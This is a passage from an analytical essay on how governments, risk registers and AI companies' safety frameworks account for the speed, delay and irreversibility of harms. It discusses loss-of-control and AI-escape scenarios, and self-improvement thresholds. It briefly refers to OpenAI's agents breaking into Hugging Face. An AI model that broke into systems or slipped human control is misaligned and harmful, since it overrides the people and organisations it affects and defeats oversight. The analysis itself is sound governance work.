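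The decision also depends on how likely the council is to learn the truth in time. The example assumed that it was sure to learn the truth within a year. If it might not, and money spent on the barrier can't be recovered, waiting is better only if the chance of learning the truth while the lake can still be cleaned is above about 56%. If the chance is only even, the council should build the barrier now.

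People may learn about a new technology's harms only by using it. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives whether or not anyone develops a piece of land. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns over time about the risks of technologies such as generative AI, and conclude that people should adopt them gradually.

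*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead assumes that people discover harms by using AI, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but has a 25% chance of doing damage of 4 in each. In the first period, the expected benefit and damage cancel out. If people can stop using AI afterwards, full adoption at once is best in Gans's model, because it is certain to reveal any damage before the second period. If they can't, the best level of adoption in the first period is only half as high, because they would be stuck with whatever they had adopted.

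This is a reason to go faster when adoption is reversible, but only if damage shows up promptly. If a harm took ten years to appear, rapid adoption would spread it widely before anyone knew.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge described a general form of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In the early years of a technology, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025). By the time people know what harm the technology does, companies have invested in it, other products depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. For example, planners can easily move a road on paper, but they find out where the traffic jams are only after people have built houses along it.

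The dilemma combines rising repair costs with learning, so the lake calculation applies to it too. Higher costs of later change are a reason to regulate early only if they outweigh the chance of regulating the wrong thing. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) notes that generative AI spread faster than policy developed, and that many risks became apparent only once the systems were in wide use. This supports the dilemma's description of the problem, but doesn't show whether earlier rules would have addressed the right risks. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that the case for strong intervention may weaken over time, although people usually expect it to strengthen as evidence accumulates.

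Collingridge didn't think the dilemma was hopeless. One common answer is to keep both the technology and its rules easy to change. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) proposes another, which is to predict as early as possible how a technology might affect society under different rules, so that people can learn about some of its effects sooner.

Making a technology more adaptable doesn't always prevent harm. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) gives the example of large quantum computers, which could break the encryption that protects much of today's data. More adaptable computers would still pose this danger, because it comes from what they are built to do. People would have to change the encryption instead, before the computers were ready.

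### Lock-in and the release of model weights

*Lock-in* means that people can no longer change a situation even if they come to regret it. One possible case is the release of an AI model's *weights*, the numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. A company that keeps the weights and offers the model over the internet can later restrict or withdraw it, but it can't recall copies of weights it has published.

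A company that keeps its weights can often reverse a mistake, as Anthropic did when it undid three days of training. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a company that can expand a technology but never scale it back, and that may not bear the full harm it does to others. They assume that both expansion and the passage of time reveal how dangerous the technology is. They recommend that a regulator limit how far the company can expand in each period and adjust the limit as it learns more. Of the policies they consider, this one has the best worst-case result, whatever the company privately knows. Their assumption that nobody can scale back seems too strong for a model that a company runs itself, but it fits published weights well.

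The Collingridge dilemma applies to the release of model weights. A company can easily hold back its weights today, but it can't know everything that strangers will do with them, and once harm appears, it is too late to withdraw the model. Most technologies gradually become hard to change, but here the company knows the exact day it will lose control and can schedule tests before then. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) recommends that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a restricted trial, then use the results of any trial to decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

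Suppose, with made-up figures, that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that releasing its weights does 5 of good if it is safe and 20 of harm if it is dangerous. Releasing the weights now has an expected value of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5. A year of testing would reduce the benefit of a safe model to 4. If testing always identified a dangerous model, testing first would be worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so the company should wait even though immediate release does more good than harm on average. If testing caught only a quarter of dangerous models, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 0.75 × 20 = 2.1, and the company should release now.

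The calculation may overstate how final release is. People can't recall the weights, but they may still be able to prevent some of the harm, for example by fixing software that the model could help criminals attack. Delaying release also achieves less if another company is about to publish an equally capable model. In the meantime, people can't run the model on their own computers, which Hugging Face had to do with another model when it investigated its breach.

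Withholding weights could also cause lock-in. If only a few companies controlled the best models for many years, they might gain enough money and political influence to keep that control, much as Kulveit and colleagues fear. A ban on releasing weights could then be as hard to reverse as a release. A short delay carries much less of this risk, especially if the restriction ends on a fixed date unless the government can show that it is still necessary. Evaluators who use AI risk frameworks to check whether a harm is "instantaneous or irremediable" would identify the danger of releasing the weights, but they would need to check the restriction in the same way.

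## How government and business risk rankings treat time

Governments and companies rarely calculate deadlines, growth factors or option values when they rank risks. Most score each risk for likelihood and impact, and time affects the ranking mainly through the number of years the scores cover. Changing that number can change which risk ranks first.

Imagine two risks that would do equal damage. Risk X has a 2% chance of happening in any year. Risk Y can't happen in the next five years, but has a 6% chance in every year after that. The chance that each happens at least once depends on how far ahead we look:

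| Period | Risk X | Risk Y |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4% | 0% |
| 5 years | 10% | 0% |
| 10 years | 18% | 27% |
| 20 years | 33% | 60% |

X ranks higher if we count seven years or fewer, and Y ranks higher if we count eight or more. A longer period isn't always better. A hospital deciding what to stock for the next two winters should prepare for X and can ignore Y. But if the only remedy for Y takes eight years to prepare, a government that wants it ready in time should have started three years ago.

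The period a ranking covers also limits how much warning it can provide. If officials look five years ahead and update their ranking every year, Y will first appear in next year's edition, when four safe years remain. That is enough time for a three-year remedy, but not for the eight-year one.

### Two years for attacks, five for accidents

The *National Risk Register 2026* (UK government, 2026) is the public version of the British government's assessment of the most serious risks to the country, and has 95 entries. For an earlier edition, the departments and agencies responsible for dealing with accidents and natural hazards estimated how likely those events were, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*. Experts from industry, charities and universities also review the risks.

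Officials choose a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the worst version of a risk that they still find plausible, and estimate the chance of that scenario alone. For a pandemic, the scenario is a new disease that makes half the population ill. They place the scenario in one of five likelihood bands, from under 0.2% to over 25% (*A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*, UK government, 2026). They also score its impact from 1 to 5, based on its most severe consequences across seven areas, such as human welfare, the economy and the environment.

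The government estimates likelihood over the next five years for accidents and natural hazards but only the next two for malicious risks such as cyberattacks, because malicious threats can change much more quickly. The shorter period is sensible for attacks, but the government puts both kinds of risk on the same chart, where the same percentage means different things. An accident with a steady 2% chance each year has about a 10% chance over five years, which puts it in the 5–25% band. An attack with the same yearly chance has about a 4% chance over two years, which puts it one band lower. A reader could convert both figures to yearly chances, but only by assuming that the chance of an attack stays steady.

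The government used to look only two years ahead for accidents as well, according to Professional Security's *UK risk register digest*. When it switched to five years, a hazard with a steady 2% yearly chance of occurring would have moved up a likelihood band without becoming any more dangerous.

### Where the long-term risks go

The register covers *acute* risks, which are distinct events that need an emergency response. *Chronic* risks are continuous problems that wear down the economy, security or people's way of life over many years. The UK government assesses these separately in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, first published in 2025, which covers 26 risks, including climate change, resistance to antibiotics and the effects of AI.

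Officials decided that the usual scoring by probability and impact works less well for chronic risks, which are long-lasting and closely linked. They instead summarised the evidence on each risk, held workshops on how it might develop, and mapped which risks would affect which others. They advise organisations to combine several chronic risks into a scenario and imagine its consequences one year ahead, then at stages up to 20 years or more.

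This approach avoids false precision, but it leaves AI and climate change off the chart that shows pandemics and floods. The chart therefore doesn't show whether the government considers AI a larger risk than a pandemic.

The two documents separate risks by the kind of harm, not by when it happens. Climate change is classed as chronic although it has already begun. A pandemic is acute, even though the next one may be decades away. A sudden event that can't happen for another ten years therefore fits neither document well, because it falls outside the register's five-year period and isn't gradual. A sudden loss of control over AI might be one example. Officials could discuss it as one possible future under AI's chronic entry, but it would have no likelihood score there.

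Chronic risks can still affect the register indirectly. Whenever the government updates it, the officials responsible for each risk must show how chronic problems make acute events worse. For example, climate change makes severe weather more likely, and AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. This applies the risk-factor argument, but only within the short period that the likelihood scores cover. If AI makes an attack more likely only from 2030, the increase won't change a likelihood score that only covers the period to 2028.

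### Asking experts about 2028 and 2036

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* is based on survey answers from 1,302 people in business, government, universities and civil society, collected in August and September 2025. From a list of 33 risks, each person chose the one they thought most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. They also rated the severity of the risks from 1 to 7, once over two years and once over ten, and the Forum ranked the risks by their average ratings.

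Some of the ranks change dramatically with the period:

| Risk | Rank for 2026 | Rank for 2028 | Rank for 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoeconomic confrontation, such as sanctions and trade restrictions | 1 | 1 | 19 |
| Extreme weather | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Harmful effects of AI | 8 | 30 | 5 |
| Critical change to Earth systems | 13 | 24 | 3 |

AI climbs further than any other risk between the two-year and ten-year lists, which come from the same survey. A company would put AI near the bottom if it planned by the two-year list and near the top if it planned by the ten-year list.

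AI ranks 8th for 2026 and 30th for 2028, but the two ranks come from different survey questions. Only about 4% of respondents, or roughly 50 people, chose AI as the most likely crisis of 2026, which was enough for eighth place because each person could choose only one risk. The two-year list also counted the low ratings of people who weren't worried about AI.

The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents saw AI's harms as fairly distant, or counted them under other risks such as misinformation. If they counted them under other risks, AI ranks low partly because of how the Forum divided up the list, not because the harm is far off. Respondents answered about ten months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the ranks don't reflect that incident.

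The two-year and ten-year lists have no separate score for likelihood. One respondent might give a very unlikely catastrophe a 7 for its severity, while another might rate it lower because it is unlikely. The average mixes these two kinds of rating, so we can't multiply it by a probability or treat it as an expected loss.

It is also unclear how respondents understood "over ten years". They gave geoeconomic confrontation a lower severity score over ten years than over two, but total damage can't be smaller over ten years, because that period includes the first two. Respondents were probably judging how bad things would be around 2036, and the Forum itself describes the list as the risks "for 2036". If so, the ten-year list leaves out much of the harm done before then, unlike the ten-year figures for X and Y.

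The survey does ask which risks cause others. Respondents see ten of the risks, selected at random, and for each one choose up to five others it is likely to trigger. Inequality was the most connected risk for the second year running. The Forum only counts these answers, so its map, like Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram of AI's effects, doesn't show how strong each link is.

### A 30-year view without a single score

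In 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of the catastrophes that could threaten civilisation over the next 30 years. The research institute RAND prepared one for the Department of Homeland Security. Its report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), reviewed published research on AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

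Rare events are harder to dismiss over a 30-year period. The chance of a volcanic supereruption is about 1 in 15,000 a year. Over five years that is 0.03%, well inside the lowest band of the British scale, but over 30 years it is 0.2%, at the top of that band. A supereruption could damage the climate of the whole planet, so even this small chance might justify some preparation.

The likelihoods Willis and colleagues report are hard to compare because the research behind them uses different periods. Estimates of the chance of nuclear war cover the whole 21st century and range from negligible to over 80%. The estimate for climate change is a less than 1% chance that warming will exceed 4°C. They give no number for AI because the technology is new and there is little evidence or rigorous modelling.

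Their summary table therefore describes each risk's worst consequences, its likelihood and the quality of the evidence, without combining these into a score. They also compare the risks in a chart that plots how widely each harm would spread against how good the evidence about it is, so neither axis measures time.

Willis and colleagues account for time partly by forecasting whether each risk will grow over the next decade. They expect the risks from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay the same or fall, and the other four risks they assess to rise, though they can't say by how much for AI. These forecasts are useful for deciding what to monitor, but they can't replace estimates of size, because a rising risk can still be much smaller than a steady one.

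They also classify damage to ecosystems, societies and human capabilities by whether it lasts for years, decades or centuries, but their scale for deaths counts only those "within a few years". A war that killed 200 million people in a month would fall in the "hundreds of millions" group. A harm that killed 2 million people a year for a century would cause as many deaths, but only 6 million in its first three years, so it would fall in the lowest group, "millions or fewer". An analyst would have to count its other deaths elsewhere, perhaps as lasting damage to society. Logan and colleagues used Hurricane Maria to illustrate this problem of stopping the count early. Here it can put a fast harm in a higher group than a slow one that kills as many people.

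Willis and colleagues use the time left before an asteroid impact to sort the possible responses, not to rank the risk. With early detection, people might deflect the asteroid or break it up in space. With less warning, evacuation may be the only option.

### Delay, persistence and reversibility

The German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU) gave time-related properties a larger role in its 1998 report, *World in Transition*. The Council sorts global risks into classes, matches each class with ways to manage it, and only then sets priorities.

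*Prometheus unbound*, which develops the same approach, defines several of the criteria for sorting risks, including probability, the amount of damage, how uncertain the estimates are, how widely the damage spreads, irreversibility, and persistence. It treats persistence as a question of justice between generations. The Council's criteria also include delay, which is a long gap between the cause of a harm and the damage.

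The classes have names from Greek myth. The Cassandra class, named after the prophet whose true warnings nobody believed, covers risks that are both probable and serious but do their damage so long after the cause that people ignore them. Climate change is an example. The recommended response relies on public discussion to build awareness before the damage appears. The Pandora's box class covers risks whose damage could be widespread, lasting and irreversible, but whose size and probability are uncertain, such as some chemicals that build up in the environment. The recommended response to these is precaution.

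The properties therefore determine how to manage a risk more than how many points it gets, which avoids counting persistence twice.

### Scoring speed of onset

Business guidance usually treats delay the opposite way. Curtis and Carey, in their guide for COSO, suggest a five-point scale for speed of onset, the time between an event and its first effects on the company. Effects that come almost instantly, with little or no warning, get a 5. A delay of days to a few weeks gets a 4, a few months a 3, several months a 2, and a year or more a 1. A Cassandra risk would get the lowest score because of the same delay that worried the German Council.

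Both approaches can be reasonable. A company has less time to react when a harm comes quickly, but it may fail to react to a slow one because it has so much time. Which problem is worse depends on how people would respond, and neither the scale nor the Council's criterion measures that.

The scale is also rough. A score of 5 combines fast effects with lack of warning, though a company can see some fast events coming for months. "A few months" is hard to distinguish from "several months". A harm that takes two years to reach the company gets the same score as one that takes fifty.

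Curtis and Carey suggest that companies first rank risks by impact and likelihood, or by similar criteria, and then review the order in light of speed and other considerations. On their charts, the size of each dot shows the speed of that risk. They warn that numerical ratings on such criteria are labels, unsuited to arithmetic, although some companies multiply impact by likelihood for a first ranking.

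If a company ignored this warning and included speed, or "velocity", in the score, the ranking could depend on whether it added velocity or multiplied by it. Say that one risk scores 10 for impact × likelihood and 5 for velocity, and another scores 16 and 1. Adding velocity gives totals of 15 and 17, so the second risk ranks higher, but multiplying by it gives 50 and 16, so the first does. The scale gives no reason to prefer one formula.

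Always using addition wouldn't solve the problem. If the company labelled the five speeds 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 instead of 1 to 5, the totals would be 20 and 18, and the order would reverse again.

The same thing happens with the made-up company that Curtis and Carey use as an example. It has 12 top risks, four of which appear below. They don't add or multiply by speed themselves, so the last two columns are only an illustration:

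| Risk | Impact × likelihood | Speed of onset | Speed added | Speed multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the price of copper | 20.2 | 4 | 24.2 | 80.8 |
| New local competitors | 17.6 | 1 | 18.6 | 17.6 |
| Breach of anti-bribery law | 16.0 | 5 | 21.0 | 80.0 |
| Changes in exchange rates | 11.1 | 4 | 15.1 | 44.3 |

Exchange rates rank last among the 12 risks, and new competitors fourth, when the company scores only impact and likelihood. If it adds speed to the score, exchange rates rise to 11th and new competitors fall to fifth. If it multiplies the score by speed instead, exchange rates rise to fifth and new competitors fall to ninth. A manager who wanted more money for currency specialists could get it by choosing to multiply. Either formula could also count speed twice.

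Another of Curtis and Carey's charts is more useful because it shows managers which harms would arrive quickly in an area where the company is slow to react. It plots impact against vulnerability, which includes how well the company has prepared and how quickly it can adapt, and again shows speed by the size of the dot. The chart comes closer to comparing speed with response time, though it measures neither precisely.

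### What the scores measure, and how accurate they are

Because their methods differ, rankings can seem to contradict one another. The British government rates the impact of its worst-case pandemic as catastrophic, gives it a 5–25% chance within five years, and calls it one of the country's most significant risks. The Forum's respondents ranked infectious diseases 27th of 33 over two years. These assessments could both be right, because British officials scored a scenario chosen for its severity, while the respondents gave a general impression of how severe infectious diseases would be around the world.

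Multiplying likelihood by impact on the British chart wouldn't give the expected loss either, because the chart scores only the worst plausible version of each harm. If the worst plausible flood has a 1% chance and would cost £10 billion, it adds £100 million to the expected loss. A milder flood with a 50% chance and a cost of £1 billion adds £500 million, so scoring only the worst case would miss most of the expected loss. Using the worst case is acceptable for planning how many rescue boats to buy, but not for deciding how much floods matter overall.

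Willis and colleagues come closer to using modelled losses than the British government or the Forum, at least for asteroids. Scientists can estimate how often asteroids hit Earth from craters and observations of the sky, but they can't make a similar estimate for AI.

COVID-19 provides some evidence of how accurate these rankings are. The UK's 2017 register rightly put a flu pandemic among the gravest risks, with up to 750,000 deaths in the worst case. But its worst case for other new infectious diseases was at most 100 deaths. COVID-19, which isn't flu, killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. The public inquiry into the pandemic concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, and recommended that officials assess a wider range of scenarios. The Forum's experts did little better in a report published in January 2020, which ranked infectious diseases tenth by impact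 and left them out of the top ten by likelihood.

We can't judge how accurate these rankings generally are from one pandemic, because an event can happen even if its estimated probability was correctly low. A better test would compare many estimates with what happened later, but that could take a very long time for rare events. If 20 independent risks each have a 3% chance of occurring over five years, we should expect only about 12 events in a century.

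Changes between editions offer a quicker but weaker check. In 2026 the British government raised the impact score for a loss of drinking water to catastrophic because a new analysis found that essential services would suffer much more than officials had thought. The earlier score had been too low, even though no disaster had exposed the mistake.

In the World Economic Forum's ten-year list, crime and illegal business fell 14 places in a single year, although the list covered nine of the same ten years as the previous one. Many of the averages are probably close together, so a small change in mood or in who answers can move a risk a long way. That seems more likely than respondents having learned something important about the next decade. We shouldn't read much into the difference between, say, 15th and 25th place.

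### Deciding what to prepare for

Officials can reasonably reply to many of these criticisms that a register is meant to help people decide what to prepare for, not to measure how much each risk matters in total. The Cabinet Office says its assessment covers a representative selection of risks rather than every risk, so that planners can prepare for consequences that many different events would share. For example, a storm, an accident or a cyberattack could cut off a hospital's electricity, and the hospital would need the same generator in each case.

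For emergency planning, a period of two or five years makes sense. Planners can train staff and fill warehouses within that time, and supplies bought for a danger 20 years away might expire before anyone needed them. The exact order of risks also matters less, because one measure can reduce several risks. For example, three risks might each have a 5% chance of causing a power cut with a loss of 100, while a flood has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 100. A generator that halves the loss from all three power cuts would save 7.5 on average, and a flood wall that halves the loss from the flood would save 5. If they cost the same, the generator should come first, even though the flood ranks highest.

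The reply does less to justify how the government presents the register. Its guide introduces a list of "the most significant risks that the UK faces", and recommends that organisations use the common scales to compare threats and set priorities. AI and climate change are absent from that list partly because the government chose to assess chronic risks by another method, but a reader could easily take a risk's absence to mean that it matters less.

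Preventing harm can also take longer than preparing for its consequences. A generator keeps a hospital running after an attack on the power grid, but a safer grid may take ten years to build, so officials who look only two years ahead will see no benefit in starting. To decide whether to start, they need to compare how long the safer grid would take to build with how soon an attack might come, and estimate the consequences of each year of delay.

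## How AI risk frameworks use speed and urgency

AI companies consider speed earlier than the British government does. Before they estimate the size of any risk, they decide which dangers their strictest safety rules will cover. OpenAI and Meta base that decision partly on how quickly people would feel the harm.

### "Instantaneous or irremediable"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's rules for AI abilities that could lead to severe harm. By severe harm, OpenAI means an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or one that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It tests new models for an ability, and prepares safeguards against it, if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

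- *Plausible*: OpenAI can identify a path by which AI would cause the severe harm.
- *Measurable*: OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- *Severe*: the harm could be as large as the definition requires.
- *Net new*: nobody could do the same thing, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: once the outcome happens, people feel its severe harms immediately, or the harms are inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy them.

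In April 2025 OpenAI put three abilities on this list: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself.

Because the fifth criterion uses the word "or", a harm can meet it by being either fast or impossible to remedy. The criterion excludes only harms that are both slow and remediable. A cyberattack that stopped card payments across a continent would meet it because people would feel the effects at once, even if engineers could restore the system within a week. A harm that took 30 years to develop would also meet it if nobody could remedy it. There is good reason to treat slow, remediable harms differently, since people have time to notice them and correct their mistakes.

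Under OpenAI's wording, a severe harm is irremediable only if it becomes inevitable once the outcome has happened. A harm measured in deaths can therefore be remediable, even though each death is permanent. For example, if a faulty product would kill 5,000 people over ten years, people could still prevent most of those deaths after the first few.

A weakness of the criterion is that it excludes harms that people could remedy, even if they would act too late to prevent large losses. Suppose an AI product causes 500 deaths a year and a simple law would stop them. If the government takes 2 years to pass the law, 1,000 people die. If it takes 20 years, 10,000 people die, which easily meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The harm fails the criterion either way, because a feasible remedy exists. Governments are often slow to act on slow harms, so such cases may be common. OpenAI says its other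 safety work covers many risks outside the framework, so the company doesn't necessarily ignore risks that fail the criterion.

Gradual disempowerment is harder to classify. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that the loss of human influence would be permanent, it meets the fifth criterion despite being slow. But governments could still stop it in its early years, and OpenAI doesn't explain when in a slow process its staff should judge whether a remedy exists. The scenario would probably fail the measurability criterion anyway, since Kulveit and colleagues are asking researchers to develop a measure.

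### The criterion in Meta's framework

OpenAI says in a footnote that its criteria draw partly on the *Frontier AI Framework* that Meta had published two months earlier. Meta has since replaced that document with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which still requires a risk to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Meta also requires a threat scenario that its staff can simulate, though it has no separate criterion for measurability.

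Meta adds an explanation that doesn't quite fit the criterion. It says some catastrophic harms may fall outside the framework because, for example, they "unfold gradually or be partially remediable". That suggests that either property could be enough to exclude a harm, whereas under the criterion a harm has to have both. The two readings give different results for two of the four possible combinations:

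| Kind of harm | Criterion as written | Explanation read literally |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate, no remedy | Included | Included |
| Immediate, can be remedied | Included | Excluded |
| Slow, no remedy | Included | Excluded |
| Slow, can be remedied | Excluded | Excluded |

Meta may have been thinking of harms that are both gradual and remediable. But the difference between gradual and remediable matters for slow, permanent harms, the kind people most often accuse AI companies of neglecting. Replacing the explanation with "unfold gradually and be remediable" would remove the ambiguity.

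The second version of Meta's framework also covers loss of control, which it defines as people losing the ability to direct, change, contain or shut down an AI system, with no feasible way to regain it. This loss is irremediable by definition, so it meets the fourth criterion however slowly it happens. Meta accepts that it may be impossible to foresee when catastrophic harm would follow, but assumes it would follow eventually because a system outside human control would not always work as intended. The framework can therefore include a risk without estimating when the harm would begin.

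Because the final harm is so hard to predict, Meta watches for two earlier failures: losing the ability to judge a model's safety before release, and losing the ability to monitor the model in use. In one of its scenarios, AI development accelerates until new abilities appear faster than the company can evaluate them. This scenario compares speed with response time, a comparison missing from the phrase "instantaneous or irremediable".

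### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's framework, published in December 2023, also tracked the ability to persuade people. OpenAI stopped tracking this ability in 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, lists what the company would do instead, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating influence operations.

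OpenAI says that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but doesn't say which criterion they fail. They might fail the fifth criterion, because propaganda often works slowly and other people can answer it. They might also fail the requirement that risks be net new, because propaganda is much older than AI, or the requirement that they be measurable, because it is hard to test how much a model could shift public opinion.

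OpenAI most likely excluded persuasion because of severity. The sentence that excludes it refers to OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which covers deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. A rigged election might cause none of these directly. OpenAI also has a second list, of "research categories", for abilities that don't meet all five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. In the same revision, it moved nuclear and radiological weapons to that list but left persuasion off both. If persuasion had failed only on speed or measurability, it would have fit naturally on the second list.

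The reason for the decision determines what evidence could change it. If the problem was the fifth criterion, a critic could point to a campaign of fake videos in the last two days before an election. Voters would see the videos immediately, and governments rarely rerun elections. If the problem was severity, the critic would also have to link the election to thousands of deaths or enormous economic losses.

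Courtney Radsch, a researcher on technology and the media, criticized the decision at the time. She told Fortune that it ignored context, because persuasion can be especially dangerous for children, for people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian countries. Her objection is mainly about who suffers the harm, which a threshold based on total deaths and dollars leaves out.

A year later, OpenAI addressed harmful manipulation again in a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers influence operations and election interference alongside hacking, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) announced the document in May and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

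OpenAI divides models into three tiers for every risk category except manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It prefers to monitor how people use its models after release because it considers tests before release less suited to this risk. Monitoring is reasonable for a campaign that builds up over a year, but it is much less reassuring for one that lasts two days, unless OpenAI can detect and stop it within hours.

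### A deadline set by ability instead of date

In its rules on self-improvement, meaning AI that accelerates AI research, OpenAI uses speed differently, to describe the pace of technical progress. OpenAI sets two thresholds for each ability it tracks, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical for self-improvement if it can do research better than any human scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI gives the example of a generation that takes four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

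OpenAI worries that at the Critical pace, new risks could appear faster than it can identify and deal with them. Suppose a safety review takes 6 weeks. At the 2024 pace of one generation every 20 weeks, the company would finish each review 14 weeks before the next generation. At the Critical pace of one every 4 weeks, the next generation would arrive 2 weeks before the first review ended, and the company would fall further behind with each generation.

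The lower threshold, High, serves as a deadline for preparation. A model reaches it when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI says that, by then, it must have made significant progress on the large investments in safety and security that the Critical level will require. Because the deadline depends on an ability instead of a date, OpenAI doesn't have to predict the year in which models will reach either level, but it does have to guess how long they will take to get from High to Critical. If that takes 12 months and the remaining safeguards need 18, the company will be six months late even if it was on schedule at High.

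Hacking has already tested this kind of planning. In April 2025 OpenAI had no standard for safeguards at the Critical level. It promised to halt further development of any model that reached this level until it had set a standard, and it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model did. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, pointed out that the company had not yet decided how to respond to Critical abilities. It also raised concerns about the thresholds, especially for hacking.

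OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*; Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*), but its new model came first. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which still linked to the 2025 framework, announced that the model met the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI had paused a significant share of its work on Astra and on hacking until that work met a tougher security standard, and it announced stronger safeguards together with the designation, so it didn't simply ignore its rule. Even so, it had to settle those safeguards within weeks, when the two thresholds were meant to give it more time.

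OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by 1 December 2026, so it isn't clear whether it will keep the phrase "instantaneous or irremediable". According to Free Press Journal, Jakob Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, spoke in August of a strong sense of urgency about preparing for similar developments outside OpenAI. He was referring to the time available to prepare, since other companies' models may reach the same level whether or not the rest of the world has finished its defences.

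### Four situations in the World Internet Conference report

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses urgency to choose responses. The Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and AI companies, universities and public bodies in several countries contributed to its report.

It defines urgency by three things together: whether harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads, and how long people have to intervene. It then compares urgency with potential consequences, which depend on how far the harm would reach, how long it would last and whether people could reverse it. This gives four situations:

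| | Limited consequences | Widespread consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Higher urgency** | Respond quickly to contain the harm | Where the harm is hard to reverse, test for dangerous abilities before release and keep ways to intervene afterwards |
| **Lower urgency** | Manage routinely and review from time to time | Monitor for a long time and adjust early |

Fraud with fake voices belongs in the top left. Each case is fairly small, but criminals can quickly repeat the fraud, so platforms need to share warnings. AI's effects on employment and education belong in the bottom right, where the Conference recommends tracking different occupations and age groups and adjusting training as the results come in.

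The Conference sets no numerical thresholds for either dimension and describes its judgements as qualitative comparisons. It expects risks to move between the four situations as AI spreads or safeguards improve. Qualitative comparisons avoid the false precision of a velocity score, but readers have to decide how to combine the three parts of urgency when those parts support different rankings. For example, the definition doesn't determine whether fraud is more urgent than an AI system escaping human control. Fraud is already happening, but people usually have some time to respond to it. An AI system that escaped human control might leave no time to respond, but this has never caused a catastrophe.

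If a framework treats harm as more urgent when it is already occurring, any unprecedented catastrophe gets a lower urgency rating. If the rating were low enough, a sudden loss of control would fall in the bottom right of the table, and the recommended response would be long-term monitoring, which is a poor response to a harm that might give no warning. The rating would rise only after the harm had happened, which may be too late because a catastrophe that people can't reverse may happen only once.

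The Conference doesn't accept this result. It recommends special emphasis on pre-release safeguards for any advance that could lead towards superintelligence, which it defines as AI that matches or far exceeds the best humans across most important abilities. It also wants developers to proceed cautiously until they have established that such systems are safe and controllable. These recommendations appear under the top-right situation, which requires high urgency. Since the Conference finds only limited real-world evidence of catastrophic AI risks, it must be basing this urgency on the speed of such a catastrophe and the short time to intervene.

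The World Internet Conference's executive summary drops the urgency condition and recommends tests before release wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. This rule is better because a test before release is useful when people may be unable to repair the damage afterwards, even if the harm has never happened before.

The definition has this problem partly because neither dimension is probability, so how often a harm already occurs has to stand in for how likely it is. That works well for fraud, which has many past cases, but poorly for rare events. A catastrophe with a steady 2% chance each year has an 82% chance of not happening in ten years, so ten years without one is weak evidence that people are safe.

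Records of present harm also have gaps. The Conference cites an OECD database, compiled from media reports, that recorded about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than that in the first eight months of 2026. It warns that the increase may partly reflect changes in news coverage and in how the OECD collects reports. Slow harms rarely make the news, so an official who judged urgency by these counts would give them too little weight, even when they have already begun.

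### Velocity in the EU's Code of Practice

The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess their most advanced models for four risks: hacking, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also agree to look for other "systemic" risks, which are large-scale risks that come from the abilities of the most powerful models.

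An appendix to the Code lists characteristics that can help a company recognise a systemic risk. One is high velocity, meaning the risk can materialise quickly and may outpace attempts to limit it. Others are that the risk compounds or cascades, setting off other harms, and that its effects are difficult or impossible to reverse. The Code calls these characteristics "contributing", and a risk can be systemic without having any of them.

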